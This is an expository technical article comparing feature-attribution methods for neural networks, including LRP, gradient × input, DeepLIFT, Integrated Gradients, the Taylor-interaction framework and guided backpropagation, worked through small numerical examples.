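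At the output this is true because the relevance there is $y$ and the derivative of $y$ with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose it holds for every neuron $j$ in some layer. For a neuron $i$ in the layer below, the basic rule gives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{a_j}{z_j}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

The ratio $a_j / z_j$ is 1 if neuron $j$ is on and 0 if it is off, so it equals the slope of the ReLU. Each term of the last sum is therefore a weight times a slope times the derivative $\partial y / \partial a_j$, and by the chain rule these terms add up to $\partial y / \partial a_i$. So $R_i = a_i\,\partial y/\partial a_i$, and the claim holds one layer down. Repeating the step down to the inputs gives $R_i = x_i\,\partial y/\partial x_i$, which is gradient × input.

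In the running example, the hidden relevances are $1 \cdot 2 = 2$ and $3 \cdot 1 = 3$, each an activation times a derivative. At the input layer, $x_1$ receives relevance $2 \cdot (1 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1) = 6$ and $x_2$ receives $1 \cdot (-1 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1) = -1$.

The result also removes the numerical problem that motivated the ε rule. A neuron with contributions of 5 and −4.99 has an activation of 0.01, so its relevance is only 0.01 times its derivative. Dividing by 0.01 cancels that factor, so the two inputs receive 5 and −4.99 times the derivative. Software that multiplies the gradient by the input avoids the division, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out.

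If $\varepsilon$ is not negligible, the ratio for an active neuron becomes $z_j/(z_j + \varepsilon)$, which is less than 1. The ε rule is then a gradient with reduced slopes. With $\varepsilon = 1$ in the lower layer of the example, the slopes are 1/2 for $h_1$ and 3/4 for $h_2$, and the scores are again 3.5 and −0.25. Higgs and colleagues used a fairly large $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 on their Lorenz-63 network, and their scores resembled gradient × input but were smoother.

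### What the scores describe

For the basic rule, the layer-wise account and the first-order account of the output are equivalent. The layer-wise account expands each neuron around zero, while gradient × input extrapolates the whole network back to zero. The proof shows that chaining the neuron expansions together gives the expansion of the whole network.

Kindermans and colleagues conclude from this that the scores, together with those of the biases, are a valid decomposition of the linear function that the network computes at the input. But that function is only guaranteed to match the network inside the input's linear region, which is why the score of 6 for $x_1$ overstates the drop of 4 from setting $x_1$ to zero.

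Kindermans and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to kinks. A trained network needs some of its weights to cancel noise, and multiplying such a weight by its input produces a score even though the input carries no information about the answer. They trained a network with 200 hidden neurons on MNIST digits and added increasing amounts of noise. Without noise, the basic rule gave crisp maps, partly because black pixels had the value 0 and so could not receive relevance. As the noise grew, the maps deteriorated, while the plain gradient stayed fairly stable. They judged the maps by eye and call this evaluation preliminary.

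### One form for four methods

Ancona and colleagues extended the result to other methods in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They start from the chain rule written as a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights and of the slopes of the activation functions along it. They then replace the slope $f'(z)$ with some other function $g(z)$:

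$$\frac{\partial^g y}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{\text{paths from } x_i \text{ to } y}\ \prod (\text{weights}) \prod g(z)$$

Only the last step of the proof above assumes that the neurons are ReLUs. For any other activation function $f$, LRP therefore replaces the slope in the gradient with the ratio $a_j/z_j = f(z_j)/z_j$.

| Method | Multiplies | By a gradient in which |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | $x_i$ | every slope is $f'(z)$ |
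| LRP-ε, with negligible ε | $x_i$ | $f(z)/z$ replaces $f'(z)$ |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ | $\dfrac{f(z) - f(\bar{z})}{z - \bar{z}}$ replaces $f'(z)$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ | every slope is $f'(z)$, averaged over inputs between $\bar{x}$ and $x$ |

Here $\bar{x}$ is the baseline and $\bar{z}$ is the sum inside the same neuron when the network receives the baseline.

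*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT. The method runs the network once on the input and once on the baseline and records how much each neuron's value differs between the two. Each step of the network then gets a multiplier, which is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. For a linear step, the multiplier is the weight. For an activation function, the Rescale rule uses the ratio in the table, or the ordinary slope when the two sums are nearly equal. Multipliers combine along paths as derivatives do, and a feature's score is its total multiplier times its own difference from the baseline.

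*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced Integrated Gradients, which leaves the gradient as it is but evaluates it at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x})} dt$$

Both methods satisfy completeness, so $\sum_i R_i = y(x) - y(\bar{x})$. For Integrated Gradients, this follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The output changes with $t$ at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\,\partial y/\partial x_i$, and integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change. Software replaces the integral with a sum. According to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually bring the total within 5% of the exact value, and users should check this and add steps if necessary. DeepLIFT satisfies completeness because its multipliers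 account for the whole change at every step, and it needs only one backward pass.

With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both give $(6, -1)$ in the running example. For Integrated Gradients, the points on the line are $(2t, t)$, where the hidden sums are $t$ and $3t$. Both neurons are on all along the line, so the average gradient is $(3, -1)$. For DeepLIFT, each neuron's output changes by as much as its sum, which is 1 for $h_1$ and 3 for $h_2$. Both multipliers are therefore 1, and combining them with the weights also gives $(3, -1)$. With this baseline, all four methods agree in any ReLU network without biases, and gradient × input is complete too, because scaling the input by $t$ scales every activation by $t$ and no neuron switches on the way from zero.

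### Saturation and thresholds

A rule that equals gradient × input has the gradient's weaknesses, including saturation. The basic LRP rule has this problem in a ReLU network, although *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* groups LRP with DeepLIFT as methods that avoid it by taking a large step instead of an infinitesimal one. For example, the function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ is saturated at $x = 2$. Its only ReLU is off there, so $f(z)/z$ is 0, and all the relevance goes to the constant 1 and none to $x$.

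With a baseline of 0, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both give $x$ the full score of 1. For DeepLIFT, the sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 0.5. The two weights of −1 cancel, so the score is $2 \cdot 0.5 = 1$. For Integrated Gradients, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line from the baseline to the input and 0 on the second half, so the average is also 0.5.

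Shrikumar and colleagues also give the example of a ReLU with a bias of −10. As $x$ passes 10, its gradient × input score jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10, and the bias gets −10. The output is still barely above zero, and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives $x$ a score equal to that small output.

In their 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues tried to show that this matters in practice. They trained a convolutional network on artificial 200-letter DNA sequences that counted as positive only if they contained both GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they display, DeepLIFT gave both patterns large scores, while gradient × input missed GATA. This is better evidence than a good-looking heatmap because they planted the patterns and knew that both were necessary. But the evidence comes from one small network, which misclassified some sequences.

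### Where the equality ends

**Biases.** LRP and gradient × input agree only if the rule includes biases in its denominators, and DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients can differ from both once a network has biases. A pair of networks from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* shows how much this matters. The first computes $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$ and the second $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$. They have the same output for every input. At $(3, 1)$ that output is 1, and with a zero baseline the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are these:

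| Method | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Basic LRP, biases in the denominators | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Basic LRP, biases left out | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses the pair of networks to argue that DeepLIFT and LRP lack implementation invariance. The argument holds for DeepLIFT, but for LRP it depends on how biases are treated, since the version that equals gradient × input gives both networks the same scores. That version has a different defect. Its scores add up to 2 while the output is 1, because they omit a bias's contribution of −1.

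DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients always agree in a network with one hidden layer, because each neuron's sum changes at a constant rate along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so DeepLIFT's ratio equals the average slope. In deeper networks, a sum can fall and then rise, as it does inside the outer ReLU of the second network, and the product of the ratios then no longer equals the average gradient.

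LRP and gradient × input have an implicit baseline of zero, while DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients let the user choose one. With a baseline of $(0, 1)$ in the running example, these two methods both give $(4, 0)$ instead of $(6, -1)$. $x_2$ gets nothing because it already has its baseline value, and $x_1$ gets the whole rise in the output from 1 to 5.

**Other activation functions.** Tanh is an S-shaped function that passes through the origin, so $f(z)/z$, the ratio LRP uses, is its average slope between 0 and $z$. At $z = 2$ the average slope is 0.48, while the slope at that point is 0.07, so saturation affects LRP less than gradient × input. In a tanh network without biases, LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at $z = 0$, so the ratio becomes very large near zero. At $z = 0.01$ it is about 50, although the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. Softplus is also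 positive at zero and has the same problem. A few features with paths through such neurons can then receive nearly all the relevance.

The z⁺ and αβ rules change the weights as well as the slopes. In the running example, getting the z⁺ scores of $(4, 1)$ from a modified gradient requires changing the weight between $x_2$ and $h_1$ from −1 to 0 and the slope of $h_1$ from 1 to 1/2. Almost any propagation rule can be written as an activation times some factor, so calling that factor a modified gradient explains little unless the modification is small.

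Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, put these rules into the same matrix form as the chain rule, but they proved limits on the scores of the αβ rule that do not depend on the size of the network's weights. The corresponding limits for the gradient and the ε rule do depend on it. The αβ rule differs because each of its denominators adds up terms of one sign, so it cannot shrink through cancellation. With $\beta = 0$, one unit of relevance at the output always gives input scores between 0 and 1, which gradient × input does not guarantee.

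Some networks multiply two activations together, as in the gates of an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word. The path formula does not cover such products. Ancona and colleagues give the example $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \text{ReLU}(x_2)$. At $(3, 1)$ the output is 2. If DeepLIFT leaves the gradient of the product unchanged, it gives each feature a score of 2, so the scores add up to twice the output. Integrated Gradients gives 4/3 and 2/3, which add up to 2.

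### The experiments of 2017

Ancona and colleagues also compared the methods on trained networks. They used MNIST networks of two designs, each with four activation functions, and networks for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), ImageNet photographs and film reviews. For each method, they measured how well the summed scores of randomly chosen features tracked the change in output when those features were set to zero.

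LRP and gradient × input gave the same results on the ReLU networks, as the proof guaranteed. LRP failed on the networks with sigmoid and softplus, as expected from the ratio $f(z)/z$. Comparing DeepLIFT with Integrated Gradients was more informative, because no theorem makes them equal in deep networks. They agreed very closely on most tasks, so DeepLIFT was usually a good substitute that needed much less computation, but not on the LSTM for film reviews. On a very shallow film-review network, all methods agreed almost perfectly because the network behaved nearly linearly. On Inception V3, the largest network, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

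### Modified gradients in language models

The modified-gradient form is now a common way to compute LRP for transformers, the networks behind current language models. Transformers contain several of the layers that break the equality. Attention layers multiply information from each word by a weight that also depends on the input, and normalisation layers divide by a standard deviation. Applying gradient × input to a product $ab$ would give each factor the full value $ab$, doubling the total relevance.

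Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, show how to avoid this without writing a separate propagation routine. The forward pass stays the same, but the backward pass treats certain quantities as constants. In the standard version of LRP for transformers, these are the attention weights and the standard deviations. A newer variant, AttnLRP, lets relevance flow through the attention weights as well and splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. Arras and colleagues prove that, for both versions, multiplying the resulting gradient by the input gives the LRP scores. They suggest setting all biases to zero as a check, because biases otherwise absorb some relevance. The scores of the standard version should then add up to the output exactly.

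*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) uses the 2017 replacement for activation functions. It rewrites $g(a)$ as $a$ times the ratio $g(a)/a$ and holds the ratio constant, so the derivative becomes $g(a)/a$. This is safer than it was for sigmoid networks because GELU, a common activation function in transformers, multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1, so the ratio cannot become large.

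The gradient computed this way is that of a replacement network, not of the language model itself. The replacement network gives the same output for this input but has some of its parts frozen. If the attention weights are frozen, for example, a word gets no credit for increasing the model's attention to another word, even if that is its main effect on the output.

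## The view that every attribution method shares out the Taylor terms of the output

The modified-gradient form covers methods that run a backward pass through the network. It leaves out methods that only change the input and record the output, such as occlusion, which scores a feature by how far the output falls when that feature moves to its baseline value. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, proposed a form that covers both. In their account, every method divides the Taylor terms of the output among the features, and methods differ only in how they divide them. They showed this for seven methods. Deng and colleagues had extended the list to fourteen by 2023, and the journal version, *Unifying Fourteen Post-Hoc Attribution Methods With Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2024), followed.

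If this is right, much of the dispute about what the scores describe disappears, because all the methods describe the same terms. A user only has to decide how to split the credit for them.

### Independent and interaction effects

The 2023 version expands the output $f$ around the baseline $b$. Each Taylor term has a degree $\kappa_i$ in each feature, which is the power to which that feature's distance from the baseline appears:

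$$I(\kappa) = \frac{1}{\kappa_1! \cdots \kappa_n!}\; \frac{\partial^{\,\kappa_1 + \dots + \kappa_n} f(b)}{\partial x_1^{\kappa_1} \cdots \partial x_n^{\kappa_n}}\; (x_1 - b_1)^{\kappa_1} \cdots (x_n - b_n)^{\kappa_n}$$

Every term belongs either to the independent effect $\psi(i)$ of a single feature $i$ or to the interaction effect $J(S)$ of a set $S$ of features, so

$$f(x) = f(b) + \sum_i \psi(i) + \sum_{|S| > 1} J(S)$$

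Deng and colleagues call an interaction term an AND pattern because it is zero whenever any of its features is at its baseline value.

### The Harsanyi dividend

The same property lets us compute the effects without derivatives. Let $f(x_T)$ be the output when the features in a set $T$ keep their values and all others take their baseline values. Every Taylor term that involves a masked feature has a factor of zero, so it vanishes, and the other terms are unchanged. So $f(x_T)$ equals $f(b)$ plus the effects of all nonempty subsets of $T$.

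This holds for every choice of $T$, which gives as many equations as there are unknown effects. They can be solved from the bottom up. Masking everything except feature $i$ gives $\psi(i) = f(x_{\{i\}}) - f(b)$. Each pair then has one unknown left, then each triple, and so on. The solution is an alternating sum of outputs:

$$J(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|}\, f(x_T)$$

Game theorists call this sum the Harsanyi dividend, after a 1963 paper by John Harsanyi on cooperative games. It measures what a coalition earns beyond what the smaller coalitions within it already earn. The equations have only one solution, so the interaction effect equals the dividend.

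The study-room model, $3\,x_{\text{book}} + 2\,x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}$, is an easy check. The output is 5 with all three objects in the picture, 3 with the book and at most one other object, and 0 without the book. The dividend of all three is $5 - 3 - 3 - 0 + 3 + 0 + 0 - 0 = 2$, which is the coefficient of the product term.

In the running example, the four outputs from the baseline table are enough:

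- $\psi(1) = 6 - 0 = 6$
- $\psi(2) = 1 - 0 = 1$
- $J(\{1,2\}) = 5 - 6 - 1 + 0 = -2$

The interaction comes entirely from $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. On its own, $x_2$ leaves $h_1$ at 0. When $x_1$ is present, $x_2$ lowers $h_1$ from 2 to 1, and because $h_1$ has an output weight of 2, its contribution to the output falls by 2.

This network has no gradient at $(0, 0)$, so the Taylor terms around the baseline do not exist. The dividends still do, which makes them the more robust definition. Deng and colleagues suggest substituting softplus for the ReLU. Softplus with sharpness $s$ is $\log(1 + e^{sz})/s$, which approaches the ReLU as $s$ grows. Its Taylor series around zero converges only for $|z| < \pi/s$, so a closer approximation to the ReLU has a smaller region of convergence. At $s = 1$ the series still converges for the sum of 3 inside $h_2$, but the softplus network returns 5.68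 at the input and 2.08 at the baseline, where the original returns 5 and 0. At $s = 2$ the series already diverges at the input.

The problem with dividends is instead the amount of computation they need. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ masked inputs, which for a 784-pixel MNIST image is a number with 237 digits. Listing all the effects for a real image is therefore infeasible, so the framework is more useful for analysing attribution methods than for computing attributions.

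Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *A Unifying Framework to the Analysis of Interaction Methods using Synergy Functions*, also built a common framework for attribution and interaction methods, limited to those inspired by game theory.

### How each method divides the effects

The general formula for the score of feature $i$ is

$$a_i = \sum_j w_{i,j}\,\psi(j) + \sum_{|S|>1} w_{i,S}\,J(S)$$

where $w_{i,j}$ is the fraction of feature $j$'s independent effect that goes to feature $i$, and $w_{i,S}$ is the fraction of the interaction effect of $S$ that goes to feature $i$. By itself, this formula excludes almost nothing. In the running example, even absurd scores of 600 and 7 fit it, with 100 times the independent effect for $x_1$ and 7 times for $x_2$. The substance of the claim is in the specific weights that Deng and colleagues derive for each method.

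Some of the fourteen methods are variants of others:

- Prediction Difference averages occlusion scores over several replacement values, and Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over several baselines.
- Occlusion-patch blanks out a square of pixels and gives each of them the same score.
- The Shapley value averages a feature's effect on the output over all orders in which the features could be added to the baseline. Deep SHAP applies it to one neuron at a time and passes the results back.
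- Grad-CAM scores locations in a convolutional layer by multiplying each activation by the average gradient of its channel.
- DeepLIFT RevealCancel is a version of DeepLIFT that treats a neuron's positive and negative contributions separately.

The table gives the weights from the 2023 version. An asterisk marks methods for which the terms are those of a single neuron's output.

| Method | Independent terms that feature $i$ receives | Share of an interaction term involving $i$ |
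|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM | its first-order term only | none |
| Occlusion, Prediction Difference | all of its own | the whole term, for every member |
| Occlusion-patch | those of every pixel in its patch | the whole term, as for any term that touches the patch |
| Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale* | all of its own | $\kappa_i / \sum_{i'} \kappa_{i'}$ |
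| Shapley value, Deep SHAP* | all of its own | $1/\lvert S \rvert$ |
| LRP-αβ*, exciting input | α times its own | $\alpha\,\kappa_i / \sum_{i' \in N^+} \kappa_{i'}$ |
| Deep Taylor (z⁺ rule)* | as LRP-αβ with $\alpha = 1$; inhibiting inputs get nothing | as LRP-αβ with $\alpha = 1$; inhibiting inputs get nothing |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel* | all of its own | by degree within its group, halved if the term mixes the two groups |

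$N^+$ is the set of inputs that excite the neuron. Under the αβ and z⁺ rules, exciting inputs also receive the terms that involve only inhibiting inputs, each in proportion to its own contribution $z_i = w_i x_i$. The αβ rule treats inhibiting inputs the same way, with the groups exchanged and β in place of α, using the original sign convention in which $\alpha + \beta = 1$.

Moving feature $i$ to its baseline removes exactly the Taylor terms that involve it, so its occlusion score is the full sum of those terms. An interaction of three features is therefore counted three times, once in each feature's score. The Shapley value averages over all orders in which features can be added. An interaction term appears when the last of its features is added, and each of them is last equally often, so each receives an equal share of the term.

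Integrated Gradients gives $x_i$ a share $\kappa_i / K$ of a Taylor term $I(\kappa)$ of total degree $K$. At a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the input, the term's slope in $x_i$, multiplied by $x_i - b_i$, is $\kappa_i\,t^{K-1} I(\kappa)$. Integrating this over $t$ from 0 to 1 gives $(\kappa_i / K)\,I(\kappa)$. In an example from Deng and colleagues, Integrated Gradients divides the interaction $x_1^2 x_2 x_3^2$ by giving two fifths each to $x_1$ and $x_3$ and one fifth to $x_2$, while the Shapley value gives a third to each variable.

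In the running example, the independent effects of 6 and 1 are the same in every row below, and the methods differ only in how they assign the interaction of −2.

| Where the −2 goes | Scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| all to $x_2$ | 6, −1 | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale, gradient × input, basic LRP |
| half to each | 5, 0 | Shapley value, Deep SHAP, DeepLIFT RevealCancel |
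| all to $x_1$ | 4, 1 | z⁺ rule |
| all to both | 4, −1 | occlusion |

This is the best argument for the framework. The earlier sections needed root points, modified slopes and paths to explain these scores, while here a single number accounts for all the differences between them. With a baseline of $(0, 1)$ the interaction is zero, so occlusion and the Shapley value return the same $(4, 0)$ as Integrated Gradients.

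Taylor terms also do not explain how Integrated Gradients splits the interaction in the first row. The method is supposed to divide an interaction by degree, but this ReLU network has no Taylor terms at the baseline and therefore no degrees. The split is all-or-nothing because the straight line between baseline and input stays in one linear region. The dividends measure the size of the interaction, but they do not determine how methods that divide by degree share it out.

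### Three principles for a fair division

In 2023, Deng and colleagues used the weights to judge the methods by three principles:

- **Low approximation error.** The attribution should cover almost all Taylor terms and leave only a negligible remainder.
- **No allocation to unrelated features.** An independent effect should go only to its own feature, and an interaction effect only to the features in it.
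- **Complete allocation.** The shares of each effect should add up to the whole effect.

Gradient × input, LRP-ε and Grad-CAM fail on approximation error because they use only first-order terms. The αβ and z⁺ rules fail on unrelated features because they assign the effects of inhibiting inputs to exciting ones. Occlusion and Prediction Difference fail on complete allocation because they count an interaction once for each input involved. In the running example, the occlusion scores add up to 3, although the output rises by 5. Occlusion-patch fails on both unrelated features and complete allocation.

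Six methods pass all three principles: Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, the Shapley value, Deep SHAP and both versions of DeepLIFT. The other eight methods in the 2023 version each fail at least one. The project page for the 2024 journal version, which presents the principles as a "sanity check", reports seven failures.

The principles give no basis for choosing among the methods that satisfy them. Both $(6, -1)$ and $(5, 0)$ are acceptable divisions of the running example, although $x_2$ lowered the output according to the first and made no difference according to the second. Deng and colleagues write that the choice depends on the task. For image classification they lean towards the Shapley value, because Integrated Gradients tends to give bright pixels a larger share of an interaction. (Terms with a high degree in a pixel grow fastest as its value rises, and Integrated Gradients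 assigns most of each such term to that pixel.) They also state that a method can satisfy the principles without being an ideal attribution.

They checked whether the principles agree with two other measures. The first was infidelity, the mean squared difference between the output changes predicted from the scores and those observed, which they measured on two sigmoid networks trained on MNIST. The second was bounding-box accuracy, which they measured on two ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and VGG-19. They took the box that people had drawn around the object, selected as many top-scoring pixels as the box contains, and computed the share that fell inside it. They excluded images in which the box covered a third of the picture or more.

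Methods that passed all three principles usually had lower infidelity and located objects slightly better on average. Deng and colleagues conclude little from these results. A bounding box reflects where people expect the evidence to be, which may differ from what the network uses, and a method can do well on both measures without dividing the interactions faithfully.

The 2020 paper reported the same two trends with a different set of principles. Its third principle was not complete allocation but an unbiased baseline, meaning one from which all features are about equally far away. A black baseline violates this principle, and with it Integrated Gradients scored the white areas in a photograph of a corgi much higher than the black ones. DeepLIFT met one of the 2020 principles, Integrated Gradients two and Expected Gradients three, whereas all three methods meet every 2023 principle. Since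 the number of principles met tracked performance under both sets, the trend is weak evidence for either.

A 2020 result from Deng and colleagues supports the framework more directly. They built explanations from Taylor terms alone and found that adding second-order terms to the first-order ones lowered the average infidelity from 0.48 to 0.27 on a convolutional network with sigmoid activations, and from 0.84 to 0.75 on one with softplus. So the terms that gradient × input leaves out carry information about how these networks respond, though much less on the softplus network.

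### Theorems about one neuron

Of the six propagation methods among the fourteen, only LRP-ε has a theorem about the output of the whole network, and that theorem relies on the known equality with gradient × input in ReLU networks. For the αβ rule, Deep Taylor, Deep SHAP and the two DeepLIFT rules, the theorems treat one neuron as the output and the layer below as the input. Deng and colleagues state this restriction, and for the same reason they left the propagation methods out of their fitting-error experiment. But their abstract and table of verdicts don't mark this difference between the methods.

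The proof for DeepLIFT Rescale depends on the restriction because Deng and colleagues take the weights from Integrated Gradients, which equals Rescale for a single neuron. The two methods can differ in deeper networks, so the weights may not apply there.

The two equivalent networks in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* are a counterexample to this view. With a zero baseline and the input $(3, 1)$, both networks output 1, and they output 2 without $x_2$ and 0 without $x_1$. The effects in both are therefore 2 for $x_1$ alone, 0 for $x_2$ alone and −1 for the interaction. DeepLIFT Rescale returns $(1.5, -0.5)$ for the first network, which puts half of the interaction on each feature, and $(2, -1)$ for the second, which puts all of it on $x_2$. No fixed way of dividing the output's effects can give both answers. The same is true of any method without implementation invariance, because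 its scores can differ between networks that compute the same function and therefore have the same effects.

LRP-ε meets a principle when analysed layer by layer but fails it when analysed over the whole network. The 2020 paper analysed it layer by layer and found that it meets the principle of low approximation error. The same paper found that gradient × input meets none of the principles, although it noted in a footnote that the two methods are equivalent. The 2023 version removed this contradiction by using a theorem about the whole network for LRP-ε, which then failed the principle of low approximation error. It still analyses the other five propagation methods layer by layer.

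DeepLIFT Rescale moved in the opposite direction. It failed on the assignment of terms in 2020 and passed everything in 2023, although the rule had not changed. Take a neuron that squares the sum of its inputs, with contributions of 2 and 1 and a baseline of zero. Its output of 9 is the sum of independent effects of 4 and 1 and an interaction of 4, and Rescale returns scores of 6 and 3. The 6 can be written as the first input's own 4 plus half of the interaction, which is a proper division, or as two thirds of the whole 9, which includes two thirds of the other input's independent effect. The 2020 paper grouped the higher-order terms in the second way and objected that the method doesn't distinguish them. The 2023 version used the first. The scores are the same either way, so whether a method gives effects to unrelated features depends partly on how someone writes the sum.

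### Theorems about a different expansion

Gradient × input poses another problem for the framework because it uses the gradient at the input, while the framework expands the output around the baseline. To prove their theorem, Deng and colleagues expand $f(0)$ around $x$ and then rearrange the result to look like an expansion of $f(x)$ around 0.

In the study-room model, the scores depend heavily on the point at which the derivatives are taken. At the zero baseline, the only first-order term is $3\,x_{\text{book}}$, so a method that assigns first-order terms would give the book 3 and the desk and lamp 0. With all three objects present, the slopes are 5, 2 and 2, so gradient × input returns $(5, 2, 2)$, the same as occlusion. These scores add up to 9, while the output is 5.

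Gradient × input can still be expressed in terms of the baseline expansion. Multiplying a feature's value by the slope of a term in that feature gives the term times its degree, as in the derivation for Integrated Gradients with $t = 1$. If the series converges, the score with a zero baseline is

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = \sum_\kappa \kappa_i\, I(\kappa)$$

Gradient × input thus gives a weight of $\kappa_i$ to every term that involves the feature. By the framework's own standards, it meets the criterion for approximation error but not the one for complete allocation, which is the reverse of the published verdict. With this correction, the general formula covers gradient × input with a single expansion point, but the correction contradicts the weights in the table.

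Whether occlusion captures interactions also depends on the expansion point. In 2020, Deng and colleagues expanded the output around the input and concluded that occlusion ignores interactions. Occluding a feature moves only that feature away from the input, so every mixed term in the expansion is zero. In 2023, they expanded around the baseline and found that occlusion gives each interaction in full to every feature involved in it. Both conclusions are correct for their own expansion, and the occlusion scores are the same in both.

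Grad-CAM's theorem concerns the first-order terms of yet another function, a linear model that takes the activations of a convolutional layer as features and replaces the network above them. The theorem also omits the ReLU that Grad-CAM applies at the end.

Only six of the fourteen methods have theorems that expand the whole network around the baseline. They are the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients and the three occlusion methods. For these six, the framework holds wherever the Taylor series converges, and for the Shapley value and occlusion it holds without a series. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) treats the broader claim as established, stating that Taylor interactions unify most popular gradient-based methods. Its summary includes methods that propagate scores through the layers, for which the unification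 holds one layer at a time.

Deng and colleagues excluded two backward-pass methods, Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation, from the framework in 2020 because neither is designed to account for the difference between the network's output at the input and its output at the baseline. They cite earlier work which found that both methods largely reconstruct the input image.

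## The view that some rules trace the propagation and lose the decision

The first three views differ on what the scores are, but all assume that the scores depend on the output being explained. The similar z⁺ maps for "cat" and "dog" already suggested that this assumption may fail for some rules.

### Methods that redraw the input

The clearest cases are guided backpropagation and deconvolution, which Deng and colleagues left out of their framework. They differ from the gradient only in how they pass back through a ReLU. The gradient passes a value back if the neuron was on, deconvolution does so if the value is positive, whether or not the neuron was on, and guided backpropagation requires both conditions. Both methods produce much cleaner maps than the gradient does. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*,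 attributed this to a partial reconstruction of the input.

Their proof uses a network with one convolutional layer, one fully connected layer and random weights. This network has learned nothing, so there is no decision to explain. The convolutional layer compares every patch of the image with a set of filters, which are small arrays of weights. A filter switches its neuron on only if the angle between the filter and the patch is less than 90 degrees. Guided backpropagation adds up the filters whose neurons are on and have a positive weight to the output. The components perpendicular to the patch cancel, and the components along it add up. For example, if the patch has two pixels with the values (1, 0) and unit-length filters are spread evenly over all directions, the average of the filters that switch their neurons on is (0.64, 0). With enough filters, the map is therefore approximately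 the image, whichever class score the backward pass starts from. The gradient also includes the filters with negative output weights, which cancel those with positive weights and leave noise.

Deconvolution also returns noise in this simple network. It starts to reconstruct the image once the network has a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. Small filters also help, because reconstructing a small patch takes few filters. In the experiments, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

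In a trained network the reconstruction is only partial, because the convolutional layers filter out patches without edges or other learned patterns. This filtering is much the same for every class. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16 but randomized its fully connected layers, the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. They also slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps hardly changed.

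### Why the z⁺ rule loses the later layers

The z⁺ rule has no extra ReLU in its backward pass, so this explanation doesn't apply to it. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found another reason why the rule's maps barely depend on the later layers.

Under the z⁺ rule, each neuron passes shares of its relevance to the neurons below, and no share is negative. The shares between two layers form a matrix $Z$ with one column for each upper neuron, and each column adds up to 1. The input scores of a network with $n$ layers are then

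$$R = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, r$$

where $r$ contains the score of the explained class and zeros for all other classes. Explaining a different class changes only $r$. Replacing the weights of the last layer changes only $Z_n$ and $r$.

A network with three layers of two neurons each might have these shares:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.5\\0.2&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.3\\0.4&0.7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.604&0.577\\0.396&0.423\end{pmatrix}$$

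Suppose the first output stands for "cat" and the second for "dog". In the layer just below the output, the relevance of "cat" splits 60 to 40 and that of "dog" 30 to 70, a difference of 30 percentage points. One layer further down, the splits are 68 to 32 and 59 to 41, a difference of 9 points. At the inputs, they are 60.4 to 39.6 and 57.7 to 42.3, a difference of 2.7 points. The maps become more alike with each layer because the map for a class is a weighted average of the maps for the neurons one layer below it, which are themselves averages of the maps below them.

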